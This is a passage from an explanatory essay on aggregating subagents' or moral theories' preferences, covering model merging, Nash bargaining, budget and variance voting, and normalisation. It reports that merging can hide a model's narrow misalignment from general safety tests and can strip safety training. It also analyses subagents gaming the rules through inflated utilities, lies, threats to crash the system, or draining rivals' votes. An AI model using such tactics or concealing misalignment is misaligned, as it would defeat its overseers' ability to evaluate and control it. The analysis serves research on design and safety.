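When merged with a benign model, the misaligned model had less influence than its share of the merge would suggest. At a 70% share, only 37% of its broad misalignment remained. Merging removed less of the harmful behavior it had been directly trained to produce. At a 60% share, the merged model kept 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the tendency to give bad medical advice. A developer who tested the merged model only with general questions might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

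Zhou and Rodolà's rescaling also removed any advantage one model might have had from larger weight changes. Without the rescaling, merging in one strongly aligned model with a share of only 10% eliminated both kinds of misalignment. These experiments merged adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen base model, so the results may differ for models whose weights have all changed.

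Merging can dilute good behaviour in the same way. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed each of two instruction-tuned models with its base model, and the mixtures' safety scores on a test of toxic text fell towards those of the base models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that people could misuse such arithmetic to remove a model's safety training.

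### Merging models with unequal weight changes

A task vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, plays much the same role in merging as K does in a sum of utilities. Task vectors tend to be nearly at right angles. If two are exactly at right angles and have lengths of 1 and 5, their sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the longer one and 0.20 with the shorter one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 give the same figures because the formula is the same.

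In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on image-recognition models fine-tuned for eight tasks. In each run they trained one model with a learning rate ten times as high as the others', which made its task vector five to seven times as long. Every merging method they tried did worse as a result. One method, TIES, drops small changes and, where some models raised a weight and others lowered it, keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. The average accuracy of the TIES-merged model across the eight tasks fell from 74.0% to 59.1%.

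*Task Alignment* (2026) found that scaling every task vector down to the length of the shortest was not effective on its own. Unlike rescaling S3's utilities, shrinking a task vector produces a different network, which may have lost the skill it was trained for. Yoshida and colleagues therefore shrank the long vector and then trained the resulting model to reproduce the original's predictions, which raised TIES's accuracy back to 73.1%.

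The length of a task vector can also depend more on the training method than on the importance of what the model learned. *Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of a mathematics model trained on the same data. One learned by imitating example answers, and the other by reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. The first copy's task vector was about 30 times as long, so it dominated a plain merge, even though reinforcement learning had strengthened the second copy's reasoning.

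Yuan and colleagues kept the largest 30% of the entries in each vector, rescaled each vector to its original length, and searched for the two weights that made the merged model's answers most consistent and confident. The merged model matched or beat methods that train on both objectives together, using about 3% of the compute. The search balanced the vectors, as normalisation would, but based the weights on the merged model's behaviour instead of forcing the vectors to be the same length.

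Choudhary and colleagues found that size isn't the whole explanation. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and another to refuse harmful requests. The refusal model had about 29 times as much training data, and its weight changes were four to five times as large in every layer. The researchers merged the two with equal weights, using four methods. The merged models still refused 81–85% of harmful prompts written to get around safety training, compared with 88% for the refusal model alone. They graded harm with at most 12.9% accuracy, which is worse than chance, compared with 77% for the grading model alone.

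The researchers then retrained the refusal model on the same amount of data as the grading model, which greatly reduced its largest weight changes. Three of the merging methods still gave a grading accuracy of no more than 10.5%. The fourth raised it to 20.0%, but the merged model refused only 29.2% of the harmful prompts. Refusal is a coarser behaviour than grading, which may be why it survives weight changes that grading does not.

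## Nash bargaining between rival moral theories

Bargaining theory deals with parties that can walk away, whereas a model can't refuse to take part in a merge. The theory measures each party's gains relative to the disagreement point, the outcome that would follow if the parties walked away. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among the deals open to such parties, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution.

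*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the Nash bargaining rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the parties, each weighted by the person's credence in it. The bargaining is a metaphor for combining the theories' verdicts. The same formula can combine the preferences of subagents in a machine.

### The product of gains

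The rule picks the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here uᵢ(a) is party i's utility from option a, dᵢ is its utility at the disagreement point, and pᵢ is its weight. The options include lotteries between other options, and an option is allowed only if it leaves no party worse off than disagreement would. Nash's original version gave every party the same weight, and the version with unequal weights is called the asymmetric Nash solution.

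Suppose S1, S2 and S3 have equal weights, and the system does nothing if they can't agree. Each party's gain is then its utility. If we leave out the equal exponents, the product of the gains is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5K = 0.32K for A and 0.1 × 0.1 × K = 0.01K for B. A's product is 32 times B's at every K, so S3 gains nothing by inflating its utilities. For B to beat A, S3 would need more than three-quarters of the total weight.

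Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that only Nash's original rule satisfies:

- Rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change the choice.
- No other option is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Parties in identical positions get equal utility.
- Removing an option that the rule wouldn't have picked makes no difference.

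Bhat and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because the Nash solution violates one of the result's conditions. The Nash solution compares outcomes A and B partly by reference to a third outcome, the disagreement point.

Splitting a party into identical copies has no effect either, because x^α × x^β = x^(α+β). A subagent with a weight of 0.2 has the same influence as a hundred copies of it with weights of 0.002 each.

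S3 can still gain from some lies. If it claims that A is worth nothing to it, the best option becomes a lottery that gives B a 38% chance, and S3's true expected utility rises from 0.5K to 0.69K. S3's choices could never expose a false K, but they could expose this lie, since S3 would have to turn down gambles that it actually likes.

### Saving the world or playing video games

Garrabrant illustrates the rule with a person who has a drive to save the world, with two-thirds of the weight, and a drive to play video games, with one-third. The person might be in any of five types of world, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour of effort is i times as likely to save a world of type i as a world of type 1. The first drive's utility is the total chance of success multiplied by 10^(10^100), a number with more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

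In a plain sum, that coefficient would take every hour for saving the world. In the Nash product it multiplies every option equally and drops out. If pᵢ is the share of time that goes to saving the world in type i, the rule maximises

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(2/3) × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3)

The best plan is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and work all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5. This gives play two of the five worlds, a slightly larger share than its weight, and the other drive still achieves 80% of what it could alone.

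Garrabrant then questions whether the wish to play extends to other possible worlds. If it doesn't, a person who never plays in world 5 gets no comfort from playing in world 1. He therefore replaces the play drive with five drives, one for each type of world, each with a fifteenth of the weight.

| Type of world | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for play, one play drive | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
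| Time for play, five play drives | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |

The total weight on play is the same in both rows. Splitting a drive into parts with different goals can change the outcome, even though splitting it into identical copies can't. Analysts who misjudge the boundaries between drives can therefore get the wrong answer even if all their weights are right.

### A scale on which two ideals agree

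S3 can use a large K, like Cookie Monster, to exploit a rule that maximises the sum of utilities, or a small K, like Oscar the Grouch, to exploit a rule that favours the worst-off. Garrabrant proved that the utilitarian and egalitarian ideals behind these rules can agree. If the parties' weights and zero points are known, the group can use lotteries, and some option gives every party a positive utility, then one can rescale the utilities so that the same option, the Nash solution, has both the highest weighted sum and the highest minimum.

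In the running example, the rescaling divides S1's and S2's utilities by 0.8 and S3's by 0.5K. Option A then gives 1 to each subagent, while B gives 0.125 to each of S1 and S2 and 2 to S3. A has the higher total (3 against 2.25) and the higher minimum (1 against 0.125). K cancels out, so neither kind of monster can exploit it.

However, S3 can still apply something like Oscar's method to the zero point. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0.49K to S3, so A improves on it by only 0.01K. The Nash solution then gives B a 37% chance, because a party that barely needs a deal has a strong bargaining position.

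### How a theory with 1% credence can win

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the Nash solution with maximising expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted sum that the firefighting robot used. They give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so even her tiny credence that they can suffer makes their suffering outweigh everything else in the sum. She therefore devotes nearly all her time and money to a project she thinks is almost certainly worthless.

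Whether the Nash solution prevents this depends on the disagreement point. Suppose theory T1 has 99% credence and favours option a₁, while T2 has 1% and favours a₂. Each theory gives its favourite a utility of 1 and the other option 0. If the disagreement utility is 0 for both, the rule chooses a₂ with 1% probability. If the options were ways to spend a budget and each theory valued money linearly, T2 could instead get 1% of the money.

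But T2 can also win outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the rule picks a₂ for certain if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

The first fraction is small when T1 would lose much less by conceding than it would if the talks failed. The second is small when failure would be barely worse for T2 than a₁.

Suppose the disagreement utilities are −200 for T1 and 0 for T2. The left side is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. The right side is 1/200 × 1/1 = 0.005, so Nash bargaining selects the option preferred by the theory with 1% credence. The result depends on T1's disagreement utility as follows.

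| T1's utility if there is no deal | Probability of a₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| −9 | 10% |
| −49 | 50% |
| −99 or lower | 100% |

Multiplying T2's utilities by a trillion would not change these figures. T2 has control because T1 would lose utility in a breakdown. If T2 also lost 2 units in a breakdown, the probability of a₂ would drop from 100% to 3%.

The outcome is surprising because the rule protects T1 in one sense. When lotteries are available, each party's gain is at least its weight times its best possible gain, counting only deals that leave nobody below the disagreement point. T1's best possible gain is 201, so it must gain at least 198.99. But option a₂ meets this guarantee, because avoiding the breakdown is enough to give T1 a gain of 200.

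Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the Nash solution is somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but isn't immune to it. They add that it isn't clear whether fanaticism is a fault.

### Choosing the disagreement point

For people, the disagreement point is whatever would really happen without a deal. For moral theories there is no such fact, so someone has to choose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three possibilities:

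- each party's worst available outcome;
- a "random dictator" lottery, in which each party gets its favourite option with a probability equal to its weight;
- something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing.

If the disagreement point is doing nothing, S1, S2 and S3 get A. If it is the random dictator lottery, or the worse of A and B for each party, they get a lottery with a one-third chance of B.

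Using the worst outcome also lets an option nobody would pick affect the result. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker is undecided between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
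| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the two theories have equal credence. Without the rat research, their worst outcomes are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, since the other two proposals have products of zero. Adding the rat research lowers the first theory's worst outcome to −50. Cash transfers then win with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would avoid this by looking for the worst outcome only on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat research.

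Kaczmarek and colleagues base the disagreement point on property rights. Each theory gets a share of the resources equal to its credence, and without a deal each share is spent as its theory recommends. In their example, Jane is torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which it is gravely wrong. If she funds fertility, contraception and malaria nets in proportions f, c and m, the result is worth 10f − 10c + 3m on the first theory and −10f + 10c + 3m on the second. With equal credence and no deal, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception, which is worth 0 on both theories. The Nash solution puts everything into malaria nets, which is worth 3 on both.

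If the first theory had 99% credence instead, it would get 9.8 without a deal, so a deal that gave it 3 would leave it worse off. The Nash solution would put about 98% of the money into fertility and 2% into nets. A theory with little credence controls little of the money, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, sees this as the approach's main protection against fanaticism.

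### Threats

Property rights protect a party only if the others would spend their shares on their own goals, but a party might do better by preparing to hurt the others. Suppose S3 can commit to crashing the system if bargaining fails. S1 and S2 would then lose 10 units each, and S3 would lose nothing. A's product becomes 10.8 × 10.8 × 0.5K, or 58.3K, and B's becomes 10.1 × 10.1 × K, or 102.0K. The system picks B, so S3 gains control without raising K or carrying out the threat.

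Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a similar case between people. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Bob is worse off than if he had never met her, whether or not he gives in. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that groups could modify themselves or make binding commitments so that others believe their threats. Ngo's agent similarly rewrites itself to make an exaggeration true.

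In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor examines a model in which each side chooses a fallback strategy and the two strategies together determine the disagreement point. This rewards hostile fallbacks, so Diffractor looks for "kinder" ones but considers the problem unsolved. The difficulty is partly that, as Esteban and Sakovics point out, the disagreement point stands for some presumably wasteful interaction after talks fail, and different interactions are possible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests dividing the gains according to each side's chance of winning if the fight continued, which would favour the stronger side.

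Developers have an advantage over human negotiators because they can write the disagreement point into the system and prevent subagents from changing it. The danger returns if a subagent can influence what the system does when its parts disagree.

### When the scale carries information

Ignoring scale also means ignoring real differences in stakes. In the earlier chatbot example, the harm part scores a nerve-agent recipe at −100, while the other two parts favour answering. If the default when the parts disagree is to refuse, the rule excludes the recipe because it would leave the harm part worse off. If the default is to answer, a refusal would leave the other two parts worse off, so the user gets the recipe. The size of the harm part's score doesn't affect either result. With refusal as the default, a score of −0.001 would also block an answer, so the harm part could veto nearly everything.

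*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each one for $10 million. The Nash solution gives them 50 tokens each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. The formula gives the same split whether Bob really gets a billion times as much from each token or merely measures his utility in smaller units.

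If Bob can pay Alice, they can both do far better if he takes all the tokens and gives her half of the billion dollars. The deal also shows that the difference in their stakes is real, because he is giving up something they both value. One reader doubted that half was a fair share for Alice, who could make at most a dollar alone. Subagents that share a limited budget of computing time might trade it in the same way, but one with nothing to give up couldn't show that its stakes were high.

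### What an insatiable party still gains

Suppose one party needs only 1% of the resources to be fully satisfied, and the other values every unit equally. If they have equal weights and would get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives the first party 1% and the second 99%, so the first is fully satisfied and the second gets 99% of what it wants. Giving the first party more would make the second worse off without benefiting the first.

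Forethought considers it attractive to divide resources between groups with different values on a cosmic scale. People with common-sense values could turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, could use all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly the best future by its own standards. Two groups that both value each extra unit of resources as much as the last would have much less to gain from trade.

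Being insatiable helps only when the other party wants little. *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) gives an example in which Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it and Abe only two-thirds. The Nash solution still gives them half each, which is 75% of what Abe wants and 50% of what Bea wants.

Nalebuff shows that the answer changes if Nash's conditions are applied to what each party sacrifices, measured from its ideal outcome. Abe then gets a third of the broccoli and Bea gets two-thirds. Nalebuff encountered the same ambiguity when he negotiated for a small company whose partner was 2,000 times its size. The two companies had to split $5 million in savings. The partner asked for 80% because money meant less to it, so it needed a larger share to benefit as much. The small company replied that if the partner cared so little about money,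 it could easily give up 80%.

Parties with diminishing returns do worse than those with linear utility. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a case where one party gets a utility of x from a share x of a pie and the other gets √(1 − x) from the rest. The linear party gets two-thirds of the pie. The other party gets most of its satisfaction from its first few slices, so it has less to gain by holding out for more.

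The effect is milder under Nash bargaining than under addition. Suppose again that S1 and S2 get ln(1 + x) from x units of computing time and S3 gets 0.1 from each unit. The two rules divide the time as follows.

| | S1 and S2, each | S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, 100 units | 9 | 82 |
| Sum, 1,000 units | 9 | 982 |
| Nash, 100 units | 19 | 61 |
| Nash, 1,000 units | 143 | 714 |

Under the Nash solution, S1 and S2 share in the system's growth, and S3's share rises only from 61% to 71%.

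An unbounded utility function can do more damage. Suppose K is 1 and a new option E gives S3 a utility of a million and S1 and S2 0.01 each. E's product is 100, far above A's 0.32, so a system that can't use lotteries picks E. Rescaling doesn't help, because E is a million times as good for S3 as B. If the system can use lotteries, the rule gives E only a 34% chance, and S1 and S2 keep an expected utility of 0.53 each. That chance would hardly change if E were worth a trillion to S3.

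The timing of the bargain also matters. Forethought notes that people might accept a small share of resources today because they mostly want goods with sharply diminishing returns. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear in resources, so a small share would no longer satisfy them. Similarly, a subagent that would accept a small share while the system is weak might keep wanting more once the system is powerful.

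### Small and grand bargains

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer at least one version of expected choiceworthiness that first normalises the theories' scores. One of their reasons is that the Nash solution depends on how many decisions the parties settle at once. They imagine Jenny, who must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving $1 million to homeless people and giving it to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory, which give the combinations of choices these scores.

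| | Total utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she settles the two questions separately, she has to toss a coin for each under the rule, and both theories get 0 on average. If she settles them together, each theory prevails on the question that matters more under it, and both get 9. This grand bargain depends on how much each question matters within a theory, and it doesn't require comparing scales across theories. A subagent with an extreme view on one subject could therefore win on that subject, but would have to give way on others.

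A bargain covering every decision for the rest of Jenny's life would be impractical, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider any smaller grouping of decisions arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, but nobody can decide on a plan for a whole lifetime. Plant thinks the problem shows only that decisions are complicated, even for people with no moral doubts.

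Plant also considers a party that overpowers the others. In a single decision, a theory with 60% credence might override one with 40%. If each is entitled to a share of future time and money, the stronger theory has a reason to cooperate, because the weaker one's help will be useful later. A subagent that could take permanent control in one step would not have this reason to cooperate.

### Lotteries and the independence axiom

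The other reason concerns risk. A philanthropist torn between two causes may want to split the money. Even if both theories value money linearly, the Nash solution can be a split, but a lottery that gives all the money to one cause is equally good under the Nash solution, as long as the odds match the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin.

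Preferring a lottery to both of its possible results violates the independence axiom. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) shows that no group preference that obeys the expected utility axioms always leads to the Nash solution. Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't apply to Nash bargaining, because the theorem requires that the composite itself rank gambles by expected utility.

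Garrabrant defends this with an example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. The following numbers fit his story, with a disagreement utility of 0 for both.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 |
| Boston | 1.5 | 4 |
| California | 1.5 | 20 |

The couple choose Boston over Atlanta, because Boston's product is 6 and Atlanta's is 2. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California. With Atlanta as the fallback if he doesn't get the job, Alice expects 1.6 and Bob 16.2, for a product of 25.9. With Boston as the fallback, they expect 1.5 and 16.8, for a product of 25.2. The couple now prefer Atlanta as the fallback, which violates the independence axiom. Their preference reverses because Bob already does so well in the other 80% of cases.

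The usual objection is that a trickster could exploit the couple by charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston once the job has fallen through. Garrabrant replies that they would decline, because they are keeping to a fair plan they agreed on. One could also save the axiom by treating "Atlanta after a fair chance at California" as a different outcome from plain Atlanta. Either way, Bob has to keep his promise when he would rather break it, and a composite system would need some way to hold its subagents to their deals.

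Lotteries are more troubling when a choice is irreversible. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others. One version of their approach gives that theory a 10% chance of deciding, and the three philosophers disagree about whether this is acceptable. Another version always picks the most likely result of the lottery, so the man is not pushed. But under that version, a subagent with 10% of the weight would never get its way in a choice between two options unless it had something to trade.

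## Trolley-problem agents that vote with budgets or normalised scores

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020), an early experiment in combining moral theories inside a learning agent, also used trolley dilemmas. It gave a simulated agent two subagents, each weighted by the designer's credence in its theory. The utilitarian subagent counts everyone harmed, while the deontological (duty-based) one counts only harm that the agent causes. The worlds were small grids with at most ten people on the track, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the results illustrate how the voting rules behave, not how well they would work in a real robot. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) later combined models based on different ethical theories, but much of the follow-up work has been mathematical.

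In the simplest grid, a trolley will hit X people unless the agent steps on a switch that diverts it towards one person. The utilitarian scores switching at −1 and doing nothing at −X, while the deontologist scores them at −1 and 0. If the agent adds the scores with equal weights, it switches when X is above 2. Multiplying the deontologist's scores by 10 would not change which action the deontologist prefers, but the agent would then switch only if X exceeded 11, which never happens in this grid.

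Ecoffet and Lehman tested two rules meant to give each theory "proportional say", meaning influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its scores.

### Votes from a fixed budget

They call one rule Nash voting, after the Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing its strategy alone. It is unrelated to the product of gains in the Nash bargaining solution. It works as follows:

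1. Every subagent starts an episode with the same budget of votes.
2. At each step, subagent i casts a vote vᵢ(a) for or against each action a. Votes against are negative.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest value of C₁v₁(a) + C₂v₂(a) + … + Cₙvₙ(a), where the C's are the credences.
4. The size of each subagent's votes comes out of its budget. If a subagent overspends, its votes shrink to fit what it has left.

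Each subagent learns how to vote through reinforcement learning, trying to maximise its own score. A large K doesn't help a subagent, because multiplying all its rewards by 100 gives it no extra votes and doesn't change the best way to spend them.

The credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets so that splitting a theory into versions that vote the same way doesn't change the outcome. Suppose deontology has 40% credence and utilitarianism 60%, and a vote of size v uses v² of the budget. If the budgets were 0.4 and 0.6, the votes would be √0.4 = 0.63 and √0.6 = 0.77, and utilitarianism would win. But if the designer then split deontology into two versions with 20% credence each, both opposed to switching, their votes would add up to 2√0.2 = 0.89, and deontology would win.

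Nash voting did badly when an episode had only one decision. Unspent votes are worthless once the episode ends, so both subagents spent everything, and the one with the higher credence won whether there were two or ten people on the track. When an episode had two trolley problems and the subagents didn't know how many people would be on the second track, they learned to save votes if the stakes in the first were low, which made the agent somewhat sensitive to stakes.

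In another grid, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, let it hit X people, or compromise by diverting it towards two people.

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontologist | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, diverting the trolley gives the utilitarian subagent nearly its best outcome and spares the deontologist its worst. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose to divert. Instead, whichever subagent had slightly more credence used its whole budget to vote for its favourite option. In a variant where each subagent trained against opponents with goals unknown in advance, the agent sometimes compromised. This suggests that Nash voting failed to compromise partly because each subagent had learned exactly how to beat its rival.

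### Votes that have to match preferences

Ecoffet and Lehman's other rule, variance voting, removes the tactics by computing each subagent's votes from its Q-values. In state s, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Here μᵢ(s) is the average of subagent i's Q-values over the available actions. The variance of those Q-values measures how much the choice matters to the subagent, and σᵢ² is the average of this variance over the states the agent meets. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when a subagent is always indifferent. Multiplying a subagent's rewards by K multiplies the top and bottom of its fraction by K, so K cancels out. The researchers derived the formula from Nash voting by assuming a quadratic cost and a fixed sequence of states, and requiring each subagent's votes to be a rescaled copy of its preferences.

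Variance voting diverted the trolley when the two credences were close. The normalised scores below show why, using ten people on the track, equal weights and the choice treated as a single state.

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontologist | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total | −0.55 | 0.97 | −0.43 |

The rule also responded to stakes, but only because it averages the variance over many states. In a single state with two actions, dividing by the standard deviation gives every preference a strength of exactly 2, however strong it was before. Suppose instead that the number of people on the track, X, varies evenly from 1 to 10, and each trolley problem is one choice. The standard deviation is then about 2.6 for the utilitarian and 0.5 for the deontologist. After dividing, the deontologist's preference for doing nothing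 is always 2, while the utilitarian's preference for switching is 0.4 when X is 2 and 3.5 when X is 10. With equal weights, the agent switches when X is above about 6.2.

In a third grid, a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. Agents trained with Q-learning often lied and then didn't push, which is pointless for both subagents. This happened because the utilitarian subagent voted for the lie as if it would also control the next step. Training with Sarsa, the remedy proposed by Russell and Zimdars, almost eliminated the problem.

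Nash voting often failed to settle on a policy during training. Variance voting was more stable, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a small example in which it would switch between two actions forever, because taking either action changes the variances in favour of the other.

### Making a rival waste its votes

Under Nash voting, a subagent might gain by creating high-stakes situations that make its rivals use up their budgets. Suppose S1 and S3 have equal credence and ten votes each. S3 steers the system to a point where one action would be disastrous for S1 but make no difference to S3. To be sure of blocking that action, S1 must outvote whatever S3 could spend on it, which may take nearly all its votes. S3 can then spend nothing and control the rest of the episode. Ecoffet and Lehman raised this worry but didn't test it. They suggest that methods for encouraging cooperation between separate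 learning agents might help.

They did demonstrate a similar weakness in variance voting. Their fourth grid adds a "doomsday" action that harms a huge number of people and that neither subagent would ever choose. The numbers below are for ten people on the track, with the choice again treated as one state.

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −10 | −300 | 138.9 |
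| Deontologist | −1 | 0 | −10 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian prefers switching to doing nothing by 9 points, which normalisation reduces to 9/138.9, or about 0.06. The deontologist prefers doing nothing by only 1 point, but normalisation reduces this less, to 1/4.5, or about 0.22. With equal weights, the agent therefore does nothing and the trolley hits ten people. The utilitarian would need more than three-quarters of the weight to make the agent switch, whereas 37% was enough without the doomsday action when X varied from 1 to 10.

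The utilitarian loses because it uses most of its voting power to oppose an outcome that was never going to happen. Extreme values about one option can therefore weaken a subagent's influence over the others. Option D weakened S1 and S2 in the same way when W-learning divided losses by their range, so S3 could gain by adding options like D.

Deleting any option that every subagent ranks below another would solve this case. However, adding a third theory that favoured doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would bring the option back. Nash voting ignored the doomsday action because the subagents did not need to use any votes on it.

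### Equal range or equal variance

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a simpler normalisation, which treats the gap between the best and worst options as equal for every theory. In the example with S1, S2 and S3, this means dividing S1's and S2's utilities by 0.8 and S3's by K.

| Option | S1 | S2 | S3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

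K no longer appears in the calculation, so the system picks A whatever the value of K. S3 would need about 64% of the total weight for the system to pick B. Equalising the variance instead also makes the system pick A at every K, and S3 would then need about 62% of the weight.

The two methods differ more when the normalisation covers many decisions. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst option is forcing ten billion people into lives of agony and the best is saving ten billion lives. She has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If the two theories have equal ranges, one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one, while saving her family covers only a minute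 fraction of the utilitarian range. She must then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Range normalisation can therefore produce its own fanaticism, because it favours theories that rate nearly every option as either best or worst.

Variance normalisation gives such a theory a smaller range, because so many of its options lie at the extremes. MacAskill and colleagues also give a geometric argument for variance normalisation. With two options, each theory's pair of scores is a point on a graph. A theory that is indifferent between the options lies on the diagonal and has no say, so a point's distance from the diagonal measures how much say the theory has. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, and the same holds with more options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* likewise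 argues that equal variance is the most plausible way to give every theory an equal say.

Averaging over many decisions can also protect a subagent that rarely objects. Suppose the earlier chatbot's harm part objects only to dangerous answers, while the other two parts favour answering every request equally strongly. If all three parts' scores are scaled to the same range, the harm part loses by 2 to 1 on a dangerous request. If the scores are instead scaled by their variance averaged over all requests, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the harm part has a preference of 200 on that request, against 2 for each of the others. This advantage comes from how rarely the harm part objects and doesn't depend on the size of its original scores. If more than a quarter of requests were dangerous, it would lose.

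Unbounded utilities cause problems for both methods. If S3 can always imagine a better option, its utilities have no finite range to divide by. Variance normalisation can sometimes still work if someone assigns a size, or measure, to each option, so that very good options count for little. Suppose each option has half the measure of the one before. The variance is then finite if utility rises by 10% from one option to the next, but infinite if it rises by 50%, in which case variance normalisation fails too.

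A designer can avoid the infinities by normalising over only the options available at the time, which MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer. Even the earlier option E, worth a million to S3, would then score only 1.025 under equal ranges, well below A's 2. The drawback is that the available options affect how much say each subagent has, as in the doomsday case. Even duplicating an option can matter. In one of their examples, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two identical ones raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence because its variance rises more. Dividing the option's measure between the two copies prevents this, but someone has to recognise them as copies, which can be hard when the options are pieces of text. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which applies voting rules to moral disagreements,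 deliberately included near-duplicates among the ten machine-written answers to each of its demonstration questions.

### Leaving out the extremes

Szabo and colleagues keep the theories' scores on their original scale but change how the rule averages them. A trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest scores for each action, up to a fraction k of the total credence at each end. They prove that low-credence theories can systematically dominate this rule if and only if their combined credence exceeds k. A weighted median takes the middle score and is never fanatical by their definition. The ordinary weighted sum is fanatical however small the credence, and so is the rule that favours the worst-off theory.

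With k = 0.1, the firefighting robot ignores the duty-based theory, which has a credence of 0.01, and searches the left room. The same setting wouldn't stop S3, which has a third of the weight. Using the median score would stop S3, because A's median is 0.8 and B's is 0.1 at every K.

But taking the median also discards strong objections that are justified. The median score for the nerve-agent recipe is 0.8, however strongly the harm part objects, so the chatbot writes the recipe. Any theory with more than half the credence decides every choice under this rule. Szabo and colleagues therefore expect moderate trimming to work best.

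### The moral parliament

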